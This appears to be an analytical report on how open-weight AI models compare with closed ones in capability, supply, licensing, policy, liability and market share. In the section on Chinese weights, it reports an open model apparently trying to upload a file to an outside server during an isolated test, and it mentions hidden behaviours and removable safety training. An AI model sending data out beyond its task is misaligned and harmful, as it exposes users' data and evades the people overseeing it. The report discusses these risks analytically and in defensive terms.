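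The choice of tests matters more. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own mix of tests, though SemiAnalysis still prefers Fable for its daily work. On the Progress Index, K3 was 95 days behind. SemiAnalysis points out that developers can build practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which would make both open and closed models look better than they are. Private tests are harder to prepare for, and the gap between open and closed models is larger on them, which suggests that open developers use such practice tasks more, or benefit more from them. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* finds that the chart of the lag has a noticeably different shape when Epoch's index replaces Artificial Analysis's.

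A lag in months is also a poor measure of the gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, which scored 51 in June, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, while the best closed model by then scored 60. When closed laboratories make a sudden jump, the score gap widens at once but the lag in months hardly changes.

Closed laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they sell. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. This gap doesn't matter to buyers, who can't rent an unreleased model, but it does matter for forecasting the next year.

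For work like Harvey's, the longer estimates are probably the better guide. In Mozilla's own comparison, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, its largest lead among the tests listed. A 92-point lead means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons.

The time it takes to specialise a model adds to open models' lag behind closed ones. Suppose a company starts with a new open model three months behind the best closed one, trains it for two months and uses it for six. The base model is then five months behind on the first day of use and 11 months behind on the last. If the true lag for the company's kind of work is nine months, the figures are 11 and 17. To outperform the best closed model, the company's own training has to more than make up for that gap, which is plausible for reading claims forms and harder to believe for long legal assignments.

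### Who pays for open weights

Specialised open-weight models depend on a continued supply of new open base models, and somebody has to pay for them. A laboratory that makes its money by selling access to its model gives away its product when it publishes the weights. Interconnects concludes that very few businesses have a financial reason to build open models, and that NVIDIA is the one clear exception because it sells chips, which everyone who trains or runs an open model needs. NVIDIA also publishes a good part of the data behind its Nemotron models, which few others do.

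Amazon, which published Ergo on 1 December, has a similar reason to release a model if customers run it on computers they rent from Amazon. Thinking Machines Lab, which worked on Bridgewater's financial model, sells a service for fine-tuning open models, so it gains from good open base models whether or not it makes them. These motives look fairly durable because the companies earn money from services that users of open models need. But they don't guarantee a strong model, and Amazon's is about three months behind the best Chinese one.

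Meta is less predictable. It published its Llama models from February 2023, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark as a closed model, which *Life After Llama* described as a pivot away from its open strategy. On 10 August it returned to open releases with Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and promised the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, to reassure investors, and to win support from users and government. If that is right, Meta would have less reason to release the weights of a model that took the lead.

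Meta has another motive, which economists call commoditising a complement. A company that earns its money elsewhere, in Meta's case from advertising, benefits when a technology it relies on becomes cheap and no rival controls it. Interconnects doubts that this justifies spending billions of dollars on each generation of models.

Chinese laboratories supply most of the strongest open models. Moonshot and Z.ai sell cheap coding subscriptions, and Interconnects reports very high demand for them even though anyone could download the models, since most people would rather pay than run a model with trillions of parameters. For these companies, publishing the weights is partly advertising. Artzi thinks Chinese industrial policy probably matters too, though he stresses that outsiders can't tell how much the state supports the laboratories. State support could keep open models coming after companies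 no longer had commercial reasons to release them, but a single government decision could also end the releases.

In November, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, but kept its weights closed (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). This is a warning sign that Alibaba may stop releasing open weights. Thomson Reuters, Engram and Bridgewater all based models on Alibaba's open Qwen family, so that decision would affect more specialised models than the same decision by almost any other supplier.

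Stan's article contrasts the launch with earlier Qwen flagships, but the change is smaller than it looks. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max line with public weights, according to a Korean forum post, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026). Alibaba had therefore opened its largest model only once before returning to its usual practice. It also promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models soon, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). These matter more to most specialisers than the flagship does, since Engram's base has 27 billion parameters and Thomson's has 397 billion.

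A supplier can also keep publishing weights but attach more conditions. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) compares the licences. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, but for GLM-5.3 in August it required companies with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review. Muse Spark Open and MiniMax M3 have $20 million revenue thresholds much like Kimi K3's. Google instead moved its Gemma models to a permissive licence. Lambert adds that courts have not tested most of these conditions, so a company such as Harvey can't be sure what they would mean in a dispute.

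### Chinese weights and American policy

American laboratories say that some of these Chinese models were built partly on their work. In a letter to two US senators on 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory of collecting about 28 million of Claude's answers between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. They allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts. That is about 25 answers per account per day, which would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary customer's use.

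Anthropic had earlier made similar accusations against DeepSeek and MiniMax. *Anthropic, U.S. square off over AI safeguards* reports that MiniMax's campaign involved 13 million exchanges and moved to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic argues that such copying undermines American export controls because it gives foreign laboratories advanced abilities without the safeguards.

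Artzi notes that, if the accusations of distillation are true, open models benefit from money that closed laboratories have already spent. Better defences at Anthropic and OpenAI would then make open base models slower or more expensive to build. But he also reports that some people doubt the accusations because of the timing and the limits of what distillation can achieve, while others find evidence for them. Lambert's view that practice now matters more than imitation supports the doubters. Cutting off distillation would therefore probably widen the gap between open and closed models, but by less than the laboratories' complaints imply.

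The US government could also restrict the models themselves. According to Mozilla, it had "debated a ban and declined it" by September. In the essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, Mark Zuckerberg argued against restrictions. He wanted the government to remove obstacles for American open models, including disadvantages in training data, which would directly benefit Meta.

By Raschka's figures, the best American open model on 3 December was 84 days further behind the frontier than the best Chinese one, so a ban would set American companies that specialise models back by roughly three months. The loss would vary by field. In law, where Muse Spark Open does much better than Kimi K3.1 Pro on Vals AI's leaderboard, a specialist might only have to repeat its training.

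Owning a copy of K3 would not fully protect Harvey from a ban. Harvey would keep the copy, but a government could forbid companies to sell products built on the model, and customers could refuse to buy them.

Some customers are already uneasy about Chinese models. Harvey's Tenet handles legally privileged work, which courts can't normally force a lawyer to disclose, and The Next Web asks who the firm's counterparty is when the underlying model comes from Beijing. A model can't send data anywhere unless the harness gives it a tool that can, so the worry that client files will flow to China is mostly misplaced when the model runs on a company's own machines or an American host's.

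Agents do have such tools, though. According to Stan, the Canadian AI company Cohere said in October that an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. Cohere competes with Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and one attempt in one test could have an ordinary explanation, such as a web address the model had memorised in training. Either way, a law firm can protect itself by blocking an agent from contacting any address that its task doesn't need, and it should want that rule for a model from any country.

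Hidden behaviours are harder to rule out. Moonshot hasn't published K3's training data, so Harvey can't check what the model learned before Harvey trained it further, and tests can only find the faults somebody thinks to look for. Closed American models have the same problem, but their customers at least have a contract with the developer.

Countries outside the US and China have a version of this problem with American suppliers. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, which sells an alternative, warned in June that renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk (Nolan, 2026). Lambert expects governments to turn to open models because he sees no other way for most of them to get started.

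### Who answers for an altered model

A company that rents a closed model can turn to the supplier if the model does damage. Artzi reports that after the July break-in, Hugging Face proposed a settlement in which OpenAI would put $100 million into Hugging Face's platform. He uses the case to show the value of having a liable party. If a company's own altered copy of Kimi K3 breaks into somebody's system, the company itself is liable. Many open models come under the MIT and Apache licences, which disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

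Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the change is significant. The European Commission's guidelines use about a third of the original training compute as the marker, and The Next Web thinks training like Tenet's almost certainly falls well below this. Most of a provider's duties then stay with Moonshot, and a European law firm has to rely on documents that come from Beijing.

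Cursor says its own training of Composer 2.5 used more than five times as much computing as the base model contributed, which would put it on the other side of that marker. Cursor would then be the provider of the altered model in Europe, with its own duties to document it. Companies therefore take on more legal responsibility as they invest more in specialising.

The developer of an open model may train it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove that training (Semafor, *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*, 2026). A company can also weaken the safety training by accident when it trains the model for another job, so it should then rerun the safety tests that the base model passed.

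A company running the model on its own servers also has to keep the surrounding software patched. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, for roughly $1,000 each (*Open-weight models*). The method may well work on other software too, which would leave a small team less time to install updates. A hosting firm takes over the patching, but not responsibility for what the altered model says.

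These burdens seem to put companies off open models more than poor model quality does. In the developer survey that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, 26% of 1,411 respondents named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models and 24% named maintenance, while 17% said the models weren't good enough. Those who had given up on open models mostly complained about the work of running them. Closed suppliers usually include the standard security audits and health-privacy terms that business customers ask for.

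### Signs that the supply is drying up

The time open models take to match closed ones would be a useful early sign. Four open models that Raschka lists (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) came out between 64 and 130 days after a closed model had reached the same score. Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, holds the current closed record of 368. An open model would have to match that score by about 19 March 2027 to stay within that range. If none had done so by mid-May, the lag behind the leading closed model would be more than six months, longer than for any of the four.

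Alibaba's promise is easier to check. If the smaller Qwen4 models don't appear within a few months, or the only sizes released are too weak to be worth training further, Qwen4-Max will look like the start of a retreat from open models. A closed flagship from Moonshot would be worse news, because Moonshot made the base models for both Tenet and Composer and has kept publishing its strongest models.

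Developers could keep releasing open weights but under stricter licences. If a licence set a revenue threshold well below $20 million, or banned the sale of products made from the model, researchers could still study it, but most companies that specialise open models could not build on it. The number of open releases would not show this change.

If releases did stop, existing specialised models would not fail immediately. The insurer's form reader would keep working for years, but Harvey would be affected sooner because its plan depends on moving to a better base model every few months. With nothing newer than Kimi K3.1 Pro to build on, its base would be about 15 months behind the closed frontier by December 2027.

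## How much use and spending has moved

New open models have kept appearing so far, and developers have moved a lot of work to them. Their share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway reached 56% in August 2026, but they accounted for only 14% of the estimated spending there. Both figures cover only one company's customers.

### Who uses the gateway

Vercel sells hosting and tools to web developers, and a team that uses its gateway can move a chatbot from Claude to DeepSeek without much work. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that the traffic comes from real applications and agents. Vercel counted more than 200,000 teams, and the heaviest users spread their work over more than 30 models on average. People who choose a gateway want to be able to switch, so they probably try a cheap new model sooner than a bank with a long contract would. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models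 Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating the figures as overall market share.

Vercel counts only the requests that pass through its gateway. If the insurer ran its form reader on its own chip, it could process 900 million tokens a month without adding any to Vercel's total. Missing such use makes the open-weight share look too low. Vercel also misses requests that companies send directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which makes the share look too high.

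The missing direct sales are probably the larger of these gaps. In late 2025 OpenRouter, a similar service, handled about one trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's own service for developers handled 8.6 trillion (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025, *State of AI*). The investor Tunguz (2026), in *Model release exhaustion*, points out the same bias in OpenRouter's rankings.

Vercel estimates spending by multiplying tokens by published list prices, because some customers connect their own accounts with the laboratories and list prices make all customers' spending comparable. A large customer with a negotiated discount therefore counts as paying full price. If closed laboratories give bigger discounts than the hosts of open models, which their higher margins would allow, this method overstates the closed laboratories' share of spending. Spending figures also understate the use of open models that companies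 run themselves, because that money goes to chip makers and cloud companies.

In the August figures, closed models accounted for 86% of spending but 44% of tokens. From these shares, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) calculated in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* that a closed token cost, on average, about 7.8 times as much as an open one.

### A second gateway

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) provides the best comparison, covering 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. The table shows its latest shares beside Vercel's.

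| Gateway and date | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel, June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78% | just over 25% |

In December 2025, Vercel's open share was 7% and OpenRouter's was 31%, probably because OpenRouter attracted more people looking for cheap models. The shares have since converged. In October, heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reported that Vercel's had passed 70%, and OpenRouter's was 73% in the second week of November. So the shift is not limited to one company's customers, though both groups had already chosen a service that makes switching easy.

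Agents also weigh heavily in token shares because they reread so much text. On OpenRouter, accounts that behave like agents made 21% of requests in November but used 79% of the tokens. In October their average request was 86,200 tokens long, compared with about 3,500 for accounts that behave like people, and 99% of the tokens agents used were input. A company that moved one long-running agent to an open model could therefore greatly raise open models' share of its tokens without moving most of its AI jobs.

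A single cheap model can also change the total. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, one version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed 77.8 trillion tokens, down 28% from the week before. The drop was about 30 trillion tokens, and the whole platform handled 250 trillion a week in late November. If nothing else had changed, the drop would have lowered the open share from 78% to about 75%.

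### Large companies are mostly still testing

Surveys count people or companies instead of tokens, and they differ from each other even more than the gateways do. In Mozilla and SlashData's developer survey, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. But in June about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026).

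Part of the difference is that developers can use a model without depending on it. Mozilla's survey found that open models reach production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to poor deployment tools. Vercel's figure also excludes usage that doesn't pass through a gateway, such as a bank running an open model in its own data centre. Both figures are consistent with most developers having tried open models and a small number of heavy users producing most of the tokens.

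*Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) reported much the same from executives in August. Scott Likens, who leads AI engineering at the consulting firm PwC, said open models were one of the top three subjects his clients raised, but that he didn't see them in use "at scale". The software company SmartBear was working out whether it could save money by sending some prompts to open models. Tanium, which makes security software, was evaluating a model from Thinking Machines Lab and had found it as good as closed models on some tasks, but had not settled how to govern its use or whether customers would accept a Chinese model. Smartsheet mostly used Anthropic's and Amazon's models and thought it might one day send simple tasks to open ones.

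These companies described something closer to a division of labour, in which an open model handles the easy requests. None described a plan to replace its general models. The interviews are a few months old, and token shares have risen a lot since then, so some of the tests may have become real use.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the expense platform Ramp, told Kulp that its business customers' spending on open-weight models was growing at a "marginal but meaningful" rate, with spikes whenever a new Chinese model attracted attention. This doesn't contradict the gateway data, because cheap models can process many tokens and still account for little spending.

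Ramp may go further than the companies Kulp interviewed. It raised $750 million in June and is considering training a model for the first time, according to Constantin. Its co-chief executive, Karim Atiyeh, said the idea had made "absolutely no sense a year ago" and now made much more. Constantin also lists Rogo, which makes AI software for financial firms, among the companies making moves similar to Harvey's, but doesn't describe its project. Ramp and Rogo, like Harvey, Intercom and Decagon, sell software with AI built into it, so their model bills grow with their customers' use. Iz Beltagy, who directs research at the Allen Institute for AI, told Kulp that open models appeal most to firms like these, which have heavy traffic and records of how people use their products, and to regulated firms that must keep data on their own machines. Ramp's interest is a sign that the economics have improved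 for companies of its kind, but it is much weaker evidence about an insurer with 500 claims a month.

### Open use is mostly not specialised use

Vercel's share of tokens counts only models that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai serve themselves on the gateway. Almost all of these are general models, sold as their developers made them. The measure excludes Kimi K3 from any other host, whether unmodified or trained further by a customer such as an insurer, so Vercel calls it conservative. Vercel described this method in July. If it still used the method in August, the 56% includes hardly any models that customers had specialised.

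OpenRouter's list supports the same conclusion. Its three most-used models in early December were all general open models (two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, plus GLM 5.3 Flash), and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth.

Neither gateway publishes the share of tokens that goes to fine-tuned models, and Mozilla's survey doesn't measure it either. The survey's closest figure is the 18% of developers who named fine-tuning or customising as a difficulty with open models, which doesn't show how many succeeded. The specialised models in heaviest use, such as Fin Apex and Composer, run inside their owners' products, so their traffic would not normally pass through a public gateway. Specialised use could therefore be quite large without appearing in any of these figures, but the gateways' rising open share is not evidence that specialised models are winning.

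Almost 13% of Vercel's paying teams used Jev, a specialised model from TypeSafe AI, within 24 hours of its launch, a record for the gateway (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). Jev makes structured decisions for other software and doesn't write free text. Its launch shows demand for a specialised model that somebody else has already trained. But trying a new model takes a team very little effort, so the number of teams still using Jev after six months would be more informative.

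### What the laboratories earn

The gateways' totals are small next to the laboratories' revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026) gives the average price on OpenRouter in late November as 14 cents per million paid tokens. At that price, 250 trillion tokens a week would bring in at most about $35 million across all suppliers. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. Even if open models accounted for all spending on OpenRouter, the effect on Anthropic's revenue would be small.

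Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, according to Patience. Revenue had grown about 147% in the second quarter. Growth also slowed in dollars, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.2 billion in the third. Patience warns against treating 45% growth in a single quarter as a crisis.

Some of the slowdown may come from customers moving between Anthropic's models. On Vercel's gateway, nine in ten teams that used Claude Fable 5 cut back on it in August. More of them switched to Opus 5, which costs roughly half as much per token, than to any other model. Anthropic still took 64% of all spending on the gateway that month, and it has taken at least 61% in every month since December. Competition from OpenAI may also have contributed. Its GPT-6 Astra took 7.7% of the gateway's spending in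 its first 12 days, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1, which launched two days earlier at the same price, took 3.7%.

About a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, or roughly $3.3 billion, came from two customers. If either moved much of its work to its own model, Anthropic would lose more revenue than if thousands of small firms did the same. A switch by the largest buyers may therefore show up early in its quarterly revenue, while a switch by everyone else would show up late.

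OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Patience writes that reports had put its annualised revenue at about $70 billion until the Financial Times gave a figure closer to $50 billion. The lower figure corrected an estimate and doesn't show that OpenAI's sales fell. Annualised revenue is one month's sales multiplied by 12, and the laboratories calculate it in different ways. OpenAI's total also includes consumer subscriptions to ChatGPT, which specialised models for claims or legal work hardly compete with.

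### How closed suppliers can lose share and earn more

Suppose companies use 100 trillion tokens a month in total. Closed models handle 90% of them at $2 per million tokens, and open models handle the rest at 20 cents. A year later, agents have increased total use tenfold, open models handle 70% of it, and closed suppliers have halved their price to $1. The following year, use only doubles, open models reach 90%, and the closed price falls to 75 cents.

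| | Total tokens | Open share of tokens | Spending on open models | Spending on closed models | Open share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 trillion | 10% | $2 million | $180 million | 1% |
| After one year | 1,000 trillion | 70% | $140 million | $300 million | 32% |
| After two years | 2,000 trillion | 90% | $360 million | $150 million | 71% |

In the first year closed suppliers lose two-thirds of their share of tokens and half their price, yet they earn 67% more. The calculation is:

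change in closed revenue = growth in total tokens × change in closed share × change in closed price

In the first year, closed revenue is multiplied by 10 × (30 ÷ 90) × (1 ÷ 2), or about 1.67. In the second, it is multiplied by 2 × (10 ÷ 30) × 0.75, or 0.5, so it halves. Closed suppliers lost two-thirds of their share in each year, and their price fell faster in the first. Their revenue fell in the second year because total use only doubled, after growing tenfold in the first, which was not enough to offset the declines in share and price.

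OpenRouter's real figures resemble those of the first year. Between early January and late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, while the average price fell 84%. Closed models still receive nearly three-quarters of the spending, so their revenue on the platform has grown about sixfold even if they received all of it in January. Most of the fall in the average price came from customers switching models, and a smaller part came from suppliers cutting prices.

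There are early signs that spending is growing more slowly than token use. OpenRouter reports that weekly spending has not kept pace with tokens since early October. On Vercel's gateway, tokens grew 59% in July and spending grew 37%, according to *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (Charles, 2026). This means spending on closed models rose by about 30%. In August, the average price per token on the gateway fell another 23.2%, and closed models' share of spending fell from 91.4% to 86%. Suppliers of closed models therefore earned less there than in July unless total tokens grew by at least 38%. Tokens had grown 29% in June and 59% in July, so spending on closed models could have risen or fallen in August.

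### What displacement would look like by the end of 2027

A fall in closed laboratories' revenue from businesses over two or three quarters, while total use kept rising, would be strong evidence that cheaper models were replacing theirs. Slower revenue growth wouldn't be enough. A higher open share of tokens would be weak evidence, since it can pass 90% while closed suppliers go on earning more. Patience expects stock market listings to replace annualised estimates with audited quarterly figures, which would make a fall in revenue easier to see.

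The open share of spending matters more than the share of tokens. If it passed half on both gateways, and Ramp's data showed a similar rise among ordinary businesses, customers would be paying open suppliers for important work as well as bulk reading. The kind of work also matters. In June Anthropic took at least 72% of spending through Vercel on coding agents, back-office agents and app generation, where mistakes are expensive. DeepSeek's gains in July came mostly from Google in consumer work such as personal assistants, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*. Losing coding or back-office work would hurt closed laboratories far more than losing consumer work.

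If the open share of spending settled at around a quarter or a third while closed revenue kept growing, that would fit a division of labour, with open models also limiting what closed suppliers can charge. If the open share of tokens began to fall, small closed models would probably be winning back the cheap work. OpenAI already does a good deal of that work. In early September, its Luna and Nano models processed more than twice as many tokens on Vercel's gateway as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol combined, for about a ninth of the spending.

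All these signs concern open models in general. Companies that host custom models, such as Fireworks and Baseten, could show whether specialised models are displacing general ones by publishing the share of their tokens and revenue from models their customers have trained. Firms that train their own models could also report what they still pay OpenAI and Anthropic. If Harvey's bill from the closed laboratories fell for a year while its customers did more work, that would be better evidence than its return to a positive margin. Ramp would be an even better case if it goes ahead with its own model, because it could publish its bills from before the switch.
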